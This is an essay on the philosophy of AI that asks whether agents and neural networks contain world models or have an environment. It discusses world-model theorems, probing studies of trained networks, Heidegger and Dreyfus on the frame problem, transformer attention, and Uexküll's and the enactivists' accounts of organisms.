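If the true probability is 0.5, the chance of coming free at most 4 times in ten is 386/1,024, or 0.377, and the chance of at most 5 is 638/1,024, or 0.623. A robot that does as well as possible will therefore choose "more than 4" when k is 4 and "at most 5" when k is 5. It switches at 5, and dividing 5 by the ten attempts gives the true probability, 0.5. If turning worked only three times in ten, the robot would switch at 3. The probability can also be recovered from an imperfect robot's choices. When k is 5, the wrong choice succeeds only about three-fifths as often as the right one, so any robot with a failure rate below 0.39 must also switch at 5.

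In general, the error of the estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

Each attempt adds two subgoals and the first move adds one, so ten attempts make a goal of depth 21. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the formula guarantees an error of at most 0.17, and with 100 attempts at most 0.053. The probability can be recovered to within 0.05 even from an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one, if it does so on goals with 1,000 attempts. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. With 100 attempts and δ = 0.1, the error for an event that happens once in a thousand times can be as large as 0.0033, more than three times the event's probability, so the agent need not have learned that the event can happen at all.

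Agents that look only one step ahead are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that even if such an agent behaves perfectly, we can't infer useful limits on the transition probabilities from its behaviour. For example, if the kitchen robot is blocked and its only goal is to be free on the next step, it should turn whether turning works 5 per cent of the time or 95 per cent, because driving never works.

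They also tested the method on a randomly generated task environment with 20 states and 5 actions, using agents that had learned from random wandering. All of these agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The model the researchers recovered was still accurate on average, and its error shrank at about the rate in the formula as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. This is encouraging, although a real kitchen has far more than 20 states.

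### Chance and hidden states

Two papers from early 2026 relax the assumptions about randomness and full observation. One of them, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026), allows an agent to choose at random as long as its failure rate is below one half. An agent with a failure rate of one half could toss a coin to choose between any two options, and its choices would reveal nothing. The guarantee is also looser. For 100 attempts, with P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the permitted error rises from 0.053 to about 0.079. But the paper also strengthens the result by showing that goals with only two alternative sequences are enough to recover the probabilities.

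His theorem still holds if the agent cannot observe the state. A robot with no working sensors could still choose correctly between "more than 4" and "at most 5". It can carry out either undertaking by moving at random, since it will end up at the chair leg often enough in the long run. It only needs to know the probability for its first move. Cifuentes points out that such an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. This is possible because the goals concern the true states of the kitchen. If they concerned the robot's observations, a robot that always received the same signal could perform perfectly without knowing anything about the kitchen.

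Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, does work with observations. He requires only that an agent do well on average, and treats its choices as bets on what it will observe after a given series of actions. Suppose two chair legs feel the same to the robot's bumper, but turning usually frees the robot at one and rarely at the other. To bet well on the result of a turn, the robot must keep track internally of which leg it has reached. So good performance requires memory that distinguishes situations where the same actions are likely to have different results. Good performance does not, in general, allow an observer to recover the transition probabilities between the hidden states, because different hidden processes can produce the same observations. Nayebi adds that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must draw distinctions its goals never test.

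### Looking inside trained networks

These theorems apply to agents that can reach many different goals. A language model's basic training only teaches it to predict the next piece of text, so researchers have looked for world models directly inside such networks. The best-known case is Othello-GPT, a small network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained in 2022 to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves, without showing it a board. They trained a second network, called a probe, to read the state of the board from the first network's internal activity. When they altered that activity to match a different board, the first network's predictions changed to fit the new board. On most theories of content, this is impressive evidence that the network represents the board, because it used the internal state that matched the board to predict moves.

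Researchers tell a probe what to look for, however, and Richens and colleagues point out that this can make it unclear whether the model is in the network, in the probe or in both together. The wider evidence is also mixed. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) lists findings that networks encode geographical coordinates and game states, but also findings that they lose track of states and perform badly when part of the structure changes. In a 2024 study, for example, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained networks on taxi routes through Manhattan until almost every route the networks produced was valid. When the researchers closed 1 per cent of the streets, accuracy fell to 67 per cent, although a good map would have made the detours easy.

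In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict the positions of planets, which it did accurately. They then trained it further to predict the force on a planet, to test whether it had also learned Newton's mechanics. Its answers implied a law of gravitation that made no sense, so it had learned to predict the orbits without learning the forces that produce them.

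*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) shows that this depends heavily on how the network is set up. In Newton's mechanics, two successive positions are enough to calculate the next one, because they give the planet's velocity and the force gives the change in it. When the researchers gave a network only the last two positions, it learned a Newtonian model. Given a long series of positions, it fitted an ellipse to them instead, as Kepler had done. Both models can predict an orbit, so accurate prediction does not show which one a network has learned. The researchers conclude that prediction is necessary for a world model but not sufficient.

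The networks for Othello, taxi routes and planets were each built for a single task, so those results do not transfer directly to the large general-purpose models of 2026. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) compared language models with an agent that planned using an explicit model of how states change. Both received the same written rules for a planning task. The agent with the explicit model was much more stable, while the language models chose invalid actions and lost track of the state. The paper warns against generalising from this one setting. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), an overview from October, says only that language models "may" develop implicit representations of states and of the results of actions. The evidence so far points to partial models that can be good enough for the training task but fail just outside it.

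### Heidegger on knowing

Even a perfect model would not satisfy a defender of the situated view. In section 13 of *Being and Time*, Heidegger argues that practical involvement with things has to come before any model of them. People are normally absorbed in what they are doing. To look at a thing merely to see what it is like, they have to hold back from making, handling and using things. They can then take it *as* something, put this into words and remember what they have said.

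Heidegger complains that philosophers begin with this last stage. They imagine a subject that goes out, grasps something and brings it back to the "cabinet" of consciousness. It is then a mystery how the cabinet's contents could agree with anything outside. Heidegger denies that a knower starts out in any such inner sphere, and he objects that nobody has explained in what sense the cabinet is "inside". He calls knowing a "founded" way of being in the world, using a term from Husserl, for whom one thing is founded on another if it can exist only within a whole that connects the two. Heidegger adds that our dealings with the world do not first arise from its acting on us either. If he is right about that, causal theories of content also start in the wrong place.

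This is persuasive as a description of people. A cook rarely inspects a knife before cutting an onion, and when she does, it is usually because the knife matters to what she is doing. But how people come to observe things does not show that nothing could represent a thing in any other way. Heidegger needs that stronger claim for his argument to apply to machines, and section 13 does not defend it.

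A representationalist can also reply that modern theories do not rely on a picture of the mind as a cabinet. On a teleological theory, what the robot's mark stands for depends on the kitchen and on how the planner uses the mark, so the robot needs no further step to get from the mark to the leg. Representations also need not come from detached observation. Millikan describes simple "pushmi-pullyu" representations, which describe how things are and direct behaviour at the same time. A hen's food call, for example, both signals to her chicks that there is food and brings them running. The skilled involvement that Heidegger puts first might itself consist of states like this.

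Defenders of the situated view also asked who the robot's map is a map for. The representationalist can answer that it is a map for the planner, which uses it without having to understand it. If every representation needed someone to understand it, and understanding meant having further representations, the series would never end. So there must be some states that a system uses without understanding them.

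Heidegger could accept this last point and ask what the use is for. The planner avoids marked spots so that the robot can reach its charger, and the robot charges so that it can clean the floor, which matters to the people who live there. A teleological theory already explains content by purpose, so it is fairly close to his view. The remaining dispute is whether a history of selection or learning is enough to give a system purposes of its own, or whether purposes exist only for someone who already has a world.

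### Husserl's place in the dispute

Philosophers have often read Husserl, himself a phenomenologist, as a representationalist, so the dispute is not simply between phenomenologists and everyone else. In his *Ideas* of 1913, he argued that every conscious act is directed at its object through what he called a noema, and that the act has a noema even if the object does not exist. In 1969, the Norwegian philosopher Dagfinn Føllesdal interpreted the noema as a kind of meaning, similar to the sense of a word. On this reading, someone looking at a chair is directed at it through a meaning that specifies what the chair should be like from other sides. The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus took this reading further and saw Husserl as a forerunner of the researchers who tried to build minds out of representations.

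Others, including Robert Sokolowski and John Drummond, think this misreads Husserl. They argue that the noema is the chair itself, considered just as it appears to the person looking at it, and not an intermediary between the mind and the chair. Husserl's attack on the idea that we perceive things by means of inner pictures supports their reading. He argued that a picture is only a picture of something for a person who takes it as one, so it cannot explain how that person came to be directed at anything. This is very close to asking for whom the robot's map is a map. If Sokolowski and Drummond are right, Husserl had already made that objection, and Heidegger's quarrel with him is more about practical involvement than about representation.

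### A model of the kitchen

The world-model theorem leaves open which of the two positions is right. According to the theorem, an observer who could give a sufficiently capable agent enough goals could work out the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues state that this does not establish whether the agent uses the model to plan, or what it knows about its surroundings. On most theories of content, a structure becomes a representation through its use, so an agent could contain a model in the theorem's sense without representing anything.

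The theorem also holds whatever goes on inside the agent. A carpenter who could manage almost any sequence of tasks in her workshop would contain a model of it in this sense too, at least if the workshop met the assumptions, because we could infer from her choices how likely each joint was to hold. Heidegger can accept this, since he never claimed that people at home in a workshop would be bad at predicting what happens there. So the theorem doesn't support the claim that being at home in a place *consists* in having a model of it.

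A model differs from an environment in another way. A table of transition probabilities records that driving from a certain spot leaves the robot where it was, but it doesn't identify the leg as an obstacle. The leg can count as an obstacle once the robot has a goal, because it makes the robot less likely to reach that goal. In the theorem, however, the goals come from outside, and the agent must be ready to pursue any of them, so it would try to get stuck against the leg as readily as it would try to get free. An agent can therefore satisfy the theorem even if nothing in the kitchen matters to it more than anything else.

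The list of states also comes from outside the robot. Before anyone can ask how likely a turn is to free the robot, someone has to decide that being blocked and being free are different states, and that the colour of the tiles and the smell of onions don't matter. A person cooking in the same kitchen has to work out what matters as she goes along, and this can change, for example when something starts to burn.

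## Why did Dreyfus think that machines had no world, and was he right?

A cook who smells burning turns round without first checking whether each thing in the kitchen bears on dinner. Hubert Dreyfus thought that the computer programs of his day could not respond like this, for a philosophical reason. He was teaching Heidegger at MIT in the 1960s when students from its artificial intelligence laboratory told him that philosophers had failed to understand intelligence for 2,000 years and that the laboratory was now succeeding. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argued that the laboratory had taken over an old mistake from the philosophers, and that its programs stored facts about a world without being in one.

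### Which facts matter?

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem in 1969, while trying to represent actions in formal logic. If a robot moves a kettle, the kettle's position changes, but the logic must also state that the tiles keep their colour and that every other recorded fact unaffected by the move stays the same. With 100 actions and 10,000 stored facts, the logic could need up to a million such statements. Logicians have since found compact ways of stating that an action leaves everything else as it was. In *Why Dreyfus’ Frame Problem Argument Cannot Justify Anti-Representational AI*, Salay considers this version of the problem solved.

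Dreyfus (2007), in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, illustrates a wider problem with a bet on a horse race. People usually consider the horse's age, past performance, jockey and competition. But the horse might be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey might have just had a fight with the owner, and an experienced gambler who hears of this will see that it matters.

Suppose a program has to place the bet. Among its 10,000 stored facts are that the horse is allergic to goldenrod, that goldenrod grows beside the track, and that it is flowering this week. None of these matters much without the other two. To check every set of three facts, the program would have to go through about 167 billion sets before the race.

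So the programmer adds a rule: if a horse has an allergy, look for the cause near the track. But she will need thousands of other rules, about wet ground, new saddles and unpaid wages, and the program must then select the ones that apply today. She could add a rule for that too, such as checking for allergies whenever plants are in flower. But that check wastes time if a vet has already treated the horse, so the program needs another rule for when to skip it. Each rule for choosing rules raises the same problem of relevance that the rules were supposed to solve.

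In 1973 Marvin Minsky, who had led the MIT laboratory, proposed that programs should store "frames", which describe typical situations, such as a child's birthday party, and list what normally matters in them. Dreyfus objected that a program must recognise a birthday party before it can use the frame. To do so, it has to go by the cake and the candles rather than the wallpaper, and it would need another frame to pick these out.

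People don't consider everything either, because they have limited time and settle for a decision that is good enough. But the philosopher Michael Wheeler (2008) argues in *Cognition in Context* that giving a machine a similar limit doesn't solve the problem. A limit that ignores relevance will exclude the goldenrod as readily as the number of seats in the grandstand, and a limit that takes relevance into account still requires the machine to work out what is relevant.

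Dreyfus thought machines had no world because programmers started with facts that had no significance in themselves and then tried to add significance. Recording that a hammer's function is hammering only adds another fact. It leaves out the nails, the house someone is building and the skill of using the hammer. For Heidegger, people start from a connected whole like this, and single things stand out within it.

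The regress shows that something must respond to what is relevant without looking up a rule about relevance, but not that only someone with a world could do this. A reflex or a habit also works without a rule telling the animal when to use it.

### SHRDLU's blocks

Researchers at MIT could avoid the problem by limiting the number of facts. Around 1970, Terry Winograd wrote SHRDLU, a program that obeyed typed English commands about blocks on a simulated table. Its "micro-world" contained only what he had put there, so he could decide in advance what might be relevant. Researchers hoped to make such micro-worlds more realistic and gradually combine them into something like the everyday world.

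In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, argued that this could not work. They distinguished a universe, which is a set of connected facts, from a world, which also includes the purposes, skills and practices that make sense of what people do. The theatre is a world in this sense, but only as part of the larger one that everyone shares. Someone selling tickets, for example, already understands money, queues and evenings out. Without that background, what people do in a theatre would make no sense, so the theatre would not be a world.

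SHRDLU's blocks have no such background. Nobody can trip over them, sell them or build a tower with them to please a younger sister. They count as toy blocks only for the person at the keyboard, who has handled real ones. A micro-world is therefore a fragment that makes sense only because of its relation to our world, and on this argument adding more fragments doesn't produce a world.

The brothers were right that researchers would not reach common sense by extending programs like SHRDLU. Winograd lost faith in the project and later taught Heidegger in his computer science course at Stanford. But the brothers' argument doesn't separate SHRDLU's narrow knowledge from its lack of any concerns of its own. A baby playing with blocks also knows very little, and it hardly understands theatres or money, but it may badly want the red block. If having a world depends on wanting something, a program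 could contain as much information as an encyclopedia and still have no world, while a creature with very few concerns might have one.

### Three attempts at a Heideggerian machine

In 1986, graduate students at the MIT laboratory invited Dreyfus to give a talk, which he called "Why AI Researchers Should Study *Being and Time*". By 2007, researchers had made several attempts to build machines along lines that he or others thought Heideggerian.

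Rodney Brooks, also at MIT, objected to robots that built an internal description of a room and planned their movements from it. His slogan was that "the best model of the world is the world itself". He built his own robots in layers, each connecting sensors to motors. One layer kept the robot from hitting things, another made it wander, and a higher layer could override a lower one. If someone moved a chair, the robot sensed it in its new place and had no record to correct.

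Dreyfus thought Brooks's approach was an important advance, because a robot with no internal description of the world can't be misled by an outdated one. But Brooks's robots responded only to a few fixed features their sensors could detect. They didn't learn, and nothing new could become relevant to them. Dreyfus compared them to ants and said they sidestepped the frame problem. He was harsher about Cog, a humanoid robot that Brooks and Daniel Dennett hoped would develop speech and skilled use of its hands. By his account, Cog achieved none of its goals. Dennett replied that progress had only been slower than expected, and blamed a lack of graduate students. Dreyfus thought the mistake was assuming that human intelligence was insect intelligence with more added.

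Phil Agre and David Chapman's program Pengi played a video game in which the player and some penguins kick blocks of ice at each other. Pengi kept track of roles, such as "the block I can kick at the penguin chasing me", and treated whichever block currently filled a role in the same way. A conventional program would have listed every block with its position. Agre took Pengi's approach from Heidegger's account of using things, and Dreyfus admitted that Agre had in one respect understood that account better than he had. Dreyfus had thought of equipment as a special class of objects, but someone hurrying out of a room just goes through the door, without dealing with it as an object that has a function.

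Dreyfus objected that Pengi had only a list of roles and a rule for responding to each. When a block was close enough, the program kicked it. It did not improve with practice, and it could not discover that something outside the list mattered. Dreyfus says that for people, a situation calls for a response that they experience as making things better or worse, and Pengi had nothing like this. He also notes that Agre never claimed to be working toward building a human being.

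Wheeler wanted to keep representations but have them contain much less. He calls these simpler representations action-oriented because they represent things only in terms of what the agent can do about them. His main example is a robot that Franceschini and colleagues built in 1992, which travels towards a light while avoiding obstacles. Its eye, based partly on a fly's, detects only motion, so the robot is blind when it stands still. As it moves, the edges of obstacles shift across the eye, and the robot uses these shifts to make a temporary map of the obstacles' directions relative to itself. A second temporary map adds the direction of the light. The robot picks the heading closest to the light that avoids every obstacle, moves, and makes new maps. It represents each obstacle only as something to avoid in a rough direction, without recording its shape or its position in the room.

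Dreyfus rejected this as a return to the approach Brooks had abandoned. A system with many representations, even simple ones, has to select those that are relevant now, which is the frame problem again. He also argued that for Heidegger all our dealings with things, including solving problems, depend on a familiarity with our surroundings that involves no representation.

The first objection would apply to a robot with a large library of maps, but Franceschini's robot has only two and uses both every time. Its real limitation, which Dreyfus found in Brooks's robots, is that it can do only one kind of thing and nothing can make it switch to another. This has little to do with whether it uses representations.

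### A better grip

Dreyfus replaced them with an account he took from the French phenomenologist Maurice Merleau-Ponty. Dreyfus says that when someone learns their way around a city, the city itself comes to look different to them, so that one street looks like the way home. They don't store what they learn as facts about the city. They respond to how things look, and the results change how things look the next time. Merleau-Ponty called this loop the "intentional arc".

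Dreyfus also thought that our bodies are drawn towards a better grip on things. In a gallery, people step back from a large painting until they can see it well, without first working out the right distance. He compared this to a radio beacon that signals to a pilot only when the plane is off course, and grows fainter as the plane gets back on course. The pilot can follow the signal without being able to say where the course runs.

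Dreyfus thinks people avoid the frame problem by responding to what matters in a situation without having to work it out. A teacher ignores the chalk dust in the corner of a classroom but opens a window when the room gets warm. She doesn't need to work out that writing "open windows" on the board won't open them. Other situations that have mattered to her remain at the edge of her attention and can draw her away from what she is doing.

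To explain how a brain could do this, Dreyfus turned to the neuroscientist Walter Freeman, who studied the olfactory bulb, the part of a rabbit's brain that first receives signals from the nose. In Freeman's model, a hungry rabbit sniffs around until it finds, say, a carrot. Finding it strengthens the connections between neurons that were active together. When the rabbit is hungry again and meets a similar smell, activity spreads through the whole bulb and then settles into a pattern, as a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl wherever it is dropped. The bulb has one such bowl, or "basin of attraction", for each kind of smell the rabbit has learned.

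The pattern readies the rabbit to eat, and if things go badly its brain switches to another pattern. Freeman found that the patterns depended on what a smell had come to mean to the rabbit, rather than directly on the smell. Learning a new smell also changed all the other patterns slightly, whereas adding an item to a computer's memory leaves the other items as they were. This matters to Dreyfus because the rabbit has no list of facts to search, and its past experience has already shaped how it responds.

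In a footnote, he adds that the model needs a form of reinforcement learning so that the brain can tell whether the expected reward is getting closer as the rabbit approaches the carrot. If the carrot is stuck, the expectation drops and the rabbit tries something else, such as dragging it.

Dreyfus presents all this as doing without representations, which is doubtful. The carrot pattern arose because it helped the rabbit eat carrots, it readies the rabbit to eat, and carrot-scented soap might set it off by mistake. On Millikan's theory, these features bring it close to a simple representation that both describes and directs. The rabbit avoids the search because its whole history acts together on its response, which is compatible with representation. Salay similarly concludes that Dreyfus was too hasty and that his argument rules out only disembodied models of cognition.

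Dreyfus was not hopeful about machines, even though Freeman had programmed his model. What counts as significant for us depends on our needs, our size, how we move, what hurts us and the culture we grew up in. A program would therefore need a model of a body very much like ours, with desires like ours, and Dreyfus thought there was no chance of anyone building one.

### Wheeler's reply

Wheeler accepts that people are always already in some meaningful context, but says that this explains nothing until someone shows how a physical mechanism could be in one. He divides the frame problem into the problem of acting sensibly within a context and the problem of switching between contexts when nobody can list them in advance.

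For the first part, he appeals to crickets. A female cricket finds a mate by heading for the side on which her eardrum vibrates more strongly. Barbara Webb built a robot to model how this works. Two nerve cells link the ears to the movements, and their activity fades at a rate that matches the rhythm of the male's song, so a song with the wrong rhythm doesn't steer her properly. The cricket never has to classify a sound and then decide whether it is relevant. On Wheeler's account, the context is built into the mechanism, because the mechanism only works in that context.

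This stops the regress, but it is less clear that it supplies a context in Heidegger's sense. The song matters to the cricket because she is looking for a mate, whereas Webb's robot steers by the same principle but doesn't need a mate. If the two mechanisms work alike, whatever makes the song matter to the cricket must lie outside the mechanism.

Wheeler suggests handling switches between contexts with networks whose parts keep changing how the other parts work. His example is GasNets, small artificial networks in which a simulated gas spreads and alters how whole groups of neurons respond. Researchers had used them to control robots in simple homing and discrimination tasks, but Wheeler concedes that the evidence was far from decisive. He thinks Freeman's rabbits work on the same principle, so he and Dreyfus largely agree on this point. They still disagree about whether representations can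 play a part in everyday skill.

### After the rules

The Dreyfus brothers had some sympathy for the neural networks of the 1980s, which learned from examples, so nobody had to write out common sense as facts and rules. But they expected trouble with generalisation. A network has to treat new cases of the same type in the same way, and there are countless ways of deciding what counts as the same type. Designers dealt with this by limiting the generalisations that a network could make, which worked for toy problems. The brothers thought that to generalise as people do in any context, a network might have to have human needs and emotions and a body that could get hurt.

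Dreyfus died in April 2017, two months before researchers at Google introduced the transformer. It picks out what is relevant by an operation called attention. For each word, or piece of a word, the network computes three lists of numbers, a query, a key and a value. It multiplies one word's query with another word's key to get a score s, and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of word j = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

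Suppose the network is processing the word "odds" in a long text about the race, and the scores for "allergic", "goldenrod" and "seats" are 2, 1 and 0. If these were the only words, their weights would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network mixes their values in these proportions and passes the result to the next layer, which makes new comparisons. Real models run many such comparisons in parallel.

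Training adjusted the numbers behind the queries and keys until the network predicted text well, without anyone writing a rule about allergies. The network doesn't have to find the goldenrod before weighing it, because it runs the same multiplication on every pair of words. A text of 10,000 words has up to 100 million pairs, which a computer can handle. The network doesn't need to go through the 167 billion sets of three words, because by the next layer the representation of "goldenrod" can already include information about the allergy.

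This stops the regress much as Freeman's rabbit does, with a mechanism shaped by past success that doesn't consult rules about relevance. Systems of 2025–26 can search thousands of files for the cause of a fault when nobody has marked the relevant ones. They miss things, as people do, but they don't get stuck at the first step. *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* held that anything similar would need a detailed model of a human body, which now looks wrong. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) still calls the frame problem unresolved and describes it as an AI's inability to tell important factors from unimportant ones by itself. That description was fair to the programs of 1972 but is hard to defend as a general claim about current ones.

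Direct tests of the frame problem are scarce and weak. Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, asked 13 language models, some of them very small, to act as a city guide. The prompt listed ten facts, including a park full of mimosa, a train delay and an apartment building that might collapse. Each model had to say which facts affected the route to a library, then revise the route after a path closed and the user also wanted to go to a museum. Several of the larger commercial models scored consistently well over five trials. But Oka devised the scoring criteria herself, and she had already done most of the selecting by giving the models a list of ten facts, which is more like one of Minsky's frames than a real street.

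Later developments have mostly vindicated Dreyfus on rules. The essay *Building Heideggerian AI*, published by Components, credits *What Computers Can't Do* with helping to lay the philosophical foundations of deep learning. This is generous, because Frank Rosenblatt had already built networks that learned from examples in the 1950s, and the Dreyfus brothers credited him with seeing that the everyday world would be too hard to formalise.

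Dreyfus's claim that machines have no world is harder to assess. *What Can Computers Do Now?* (Schuering and Schmid, 2024) concluded that AI had not fully disproved him, but also noted how open-ended his claims were. *The Metaphysics We Train* (Shakeri, 2026) grants that attention finds relevant features without a regress of rules, but argues that the machine still has no world. Shakeri says it computes relevance by multiplying lists of numbers and doesn't care about anything. In Shakeri's view, it can be 60 per cent confident in one interpretation and 40 per cent in another, but it can't recognise when a situation requires commitment instead of calculation.

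The multiplication can't be what rules out caring, because someone could describe Freeman's rabbit just as coldly, as electrical activity settling into a low-energy state, and Dreyfus thought this description fitted an animal to which carrots mattered. A better contrast is that the rabbit's brain changes with each significant encounter, while a network's weights usually stay fixed after training. Text the network has just read can change its responses, but only while it has access to that text. During training, though, every example can alter weights that the network uses for many other things, which is quite close to what Freeman saw in rabbits. So the contrast is real but a matter of degree, and engineers could reduce it by letting networks keep learning.

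Dreyfus's deeper reason was that relevance depends on needs. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) develops a similar idea, that values work as filters, directing an animal's attention to dangers and opportunities and letting it ignore most of the rest. But trained networks can follow human standards of relevance without human needs, because they learned from text by people who had those needs. Dreyfus could say that their sense of what matters comes from our world, as it did with SHRDLU's blocks. They now take so much from our world, however, that failures of common sense are no longer good evidence that they lack one of their own, and those failures were his main evidence.

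Knowing what matters to someone else is also different from having something matter to oneself. A vet can know that goldenrod is bad for an allergic horse without being allergic herself, though she does have needs of her own. A network that points out the goldenrod has no bet on the race, and nobody has yet shown that it has any needs.

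## Does having an environment require being alive?

Animals have needs of their own, which they did not learn from human text. If needs make things relevant, as Dreyfus thought, even a very simple animal should have an environment, and comparing it with a machine may show what the machine lacks. Jakob von Uexküll's favourite example of such an animal was the tick. Later philosophers and biologists, who call their approach enactive, developed his contrast between animals and machines into an argument that things can matter only to a system that must keep itself in existence.

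### The tick

*A stroll through the worlds of robots and animals* (Ziemke and Sharkey, 2001) retells Uexküll's description of how a female tick feeds. She hangs motionless on a twig until a mammal passes. When she smells the butyric acid given off by its skin glands, her legs let go. If she lands on the animal, touching its hair sets her moving about until she reaches skin. The warmth of the skin then makes her bore in and drink.

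Uexküll called each of these steps a functional circle, which runs from an object through the animal's senses and muscles and back to the object. A feature of the mammal acts on one of the tick's sense organs and becomes a cue for her. She responds, and her response changes her relation to the mammal, which brings on the next cue. Once she has dropped, for example, the hair guides her instead of the smell.

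The mammal also has a colour, a shape and a voice, and there is moss and birdsong around the waiting tick. None of this sets off a response in her, so none of it belongs to her environment. Uexküll held that only three of the hundreds of stimuli from the mammal's body become cues. There may not be a mammal for her, only a smell, then a texture, then a warm surface. There is no blood as such for her either, since Uexküll reported that a tick will pierce an artificial membrane and drink any liquid of the right temperature. He thought that having so little in her environment made her actions reliable, and that this reliability mattered more to her than a richer environment would.

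An engineer could reproduce all three circles with an acid detector, a contact switch and a thermometer, each connected to a motor. Uexküll admitted that the tick's behaviour consists of three reflexes with ordinary physical or chemical triggers, but he still denied that machines are subjects as animals are. People assemble a watch from finished parts and have to repair it when it breaks, whereas a newt grows outwards from a single cell, forms its own organs and, like many animals, can heal. The people who build a machine set the rules it follows, and only people can change them. Uexküll also believed that living tissue has a special life-energy. Biologists abandoned that idea long ago, so the rest of his contrast cannot depend on it.

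### Can a robot have an Umwelt?

Between 1948 and 1950 the neurophysiologist Grey Walter built two electronic tortoises, Elmer and Elsie. Each had a photoelectric cell and a touch contact. As Ziemke and Sharkey describe them, they moved towards moderate light and away from bright light, obstacles and steep slopes. But when their batteries ran low, the bright light of their hutch attracted them, and they went in and recharged. Once they were fully charged, the light repelled them again, much as food loses its appeal after a meal.

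In the 1980s Rodney Brooks borrowed Uexküll's term *Merkwelt*, the perceptual half of an Umwelt, and wrote that each kind of robot would have its own, depending on its sensors. Yazıcı (2018) notes in *The Relevance of Umwelt Theory in Embodied Artificial Intelligence Research* that Brooks wanted only the link between perception and action from Uexküll's theory. Around 2000, researchers began to debate whether robots have the rest of an Umwelt.

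Emmeche (2001), in *Does a robot have an Umwelt?*, argues that robots are only partly situated, because they do not experience an Umwelt in the full sense. He defines an Umwelt as the parts of an animal's surroundings that it selects with its senses, according to its organisation and biological needs, as it experiences them. He thinks that organisms consist of ordinary matter, with no added life-energy, and that experience arises from how this matter is organised. He also thinks that a biologist who describes only how an eye detects light leaves out something real. He warns against mistaking a model of life for an instance of it, since a robot can be a useful model of an autonomous animal without being autonomous itself.

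In his reply, *UMWELTS and Artificial Devices*, Gudwin replaced "biological needs" in the definition with "internal objectives", and "sense organs" with "sensory and actuative devices", so that robots qualified. He imagined a system that can detect green but not red, standing among green and red boxes. The green boxes are its Umwelt, and they are there whatever the system does. Gudwin thought that Emmeche had confused an Umwelt with a system's internal representation of it, which only some robots have.

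This makes the question too easy. An outside observer can find out what a sensor detects, and on Gudwin's account a smoke alarm has an Umwelt of smoke. His definition includes objectives, but they don't affect his answer, because he determines a system's Umwelt from its sensors alone. Still, replacing needs with objectives, as he does, raises the right question, which is what gets lost in the change. He accepts that natural selection gave organisms their objectives, whereas a designer has to supply a robot's.

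Ziemke (2002), in *On the epigenesis of meaning in robots and organisms*, reports that the semiotician Winfried Nöth, who studies signs, found four similarities between robots and organisms. Both sense only part of their surroundings, respond selectively, can have internal representations, and have separate parts for perceiving and acting. For Nöth, the decisive difference was that a machine's ultimate goals always come from the engineer who designed it and the user who switches it on, so the meaning of its signals lies with them.

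Ziemke shows how odd it can seem to say that a robot's words have meaning only for the people who own it. Suppose a family buys a robot child, which learns the names of the people and the dog. Without the family knowing, it also plays with the neighbours' children and picks up new words from them. The family has never heard the robot use these words, so it is hard to insist that the words have meaning only for the family.

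Even so, Ziemke agrees that such a robot would have no meanings of its own. His main reason comes from his work with Sharkey, which contrasted bodies that people build with bodies that build themselves. They conceded that some robots already had, to a degree, the properties that Uexküll reserved for organisms, such as adaptation and the use of signs. But in the humanoid robots of the time, only the software developed. The body was complete before learning began and did nothing to produce itself. An animal's body and behaviour develop together from one cell, and both help to keep the animal alive. Ziemke therefore recommends that anyone who wants an artificial mind first try to make a system that creates and maintains itself, even if it turns out to be very unlike a human being.

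Growth alone can't explain the difference, since a crystal grows outwards from a seed too, and nothing matters to a crystal. If building one's own body is important, it must be because of what an organism has to do to keep existing.

### The enactive argument

The philosopher Hans Jonas described an organism as having a "needful freedom". It is free because it can act, and because it outlasts any particular matter in its body. It is needful because it must keep acting to replace that matter. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela had a more technical notion, *autopoiesis*, or self-production. In a living cell, chemical processes produce components, including the membrane, and these components keep the same processes going. Varela later connected this idea with Jonas's, and Ezequiel Di Paolo refined the result. The argument needs three terms:

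- A system is *autonomous* if it consists of processes that depend on one another to continue, and that together mark the system off from its surroundings.
- A system is *precarious* if it ceases to exist unless it keeps acting to maintain itself.
- A system is *adaptive* if it regulates itself in relation to the limits within which it can survive, for instance by changing course before it reaches them.

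Beer and Di Paolo (2023), in *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, distinguish systemic, processual and thermodynamic forms of precariousness. Roughly, the whole system can fall apart, the processes that make it up can stop, or the usable energy can run out.

With these terms, the argument runs as follows:

1. To have an environment, a system must have surroundings that matter to it.
2. Things matter to a system only if they can be good or bad for the system itself, as opposed to someone who owns or observes it.
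3. There is such a self only if the system produces and maintains its own identity, so it must be autonomous.
4. Things can be good or bad for it only if it can fail to maintain itself, so it must be precarious.
5. Things matter *to* it, beyond affecting its chances, only if it responds to how well it is doing, so it must be adaptive.
6. Only an autonomous, precarious and adaptive system therefore has an environment.

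A candle flame shows why the fifth step is included. The flame's heat melts and vaporises wax, the vapour feeds the flame, and the flame goes out if this stops. It is precarious and has at least something like autonomy, but it does nothing about an approaching draught. A bacterium that swims towards a higher concentration of sugar does respond to whether its conditions are getting better or worse. Sugar in itself is only a molecule, and it becomes food because the bacterium needs it.

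Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, applied this argument to design. They proposed that designers create conditions in which an agent can produce and sustain its own identity while at risk of losing it, rather than try to build finished agents.

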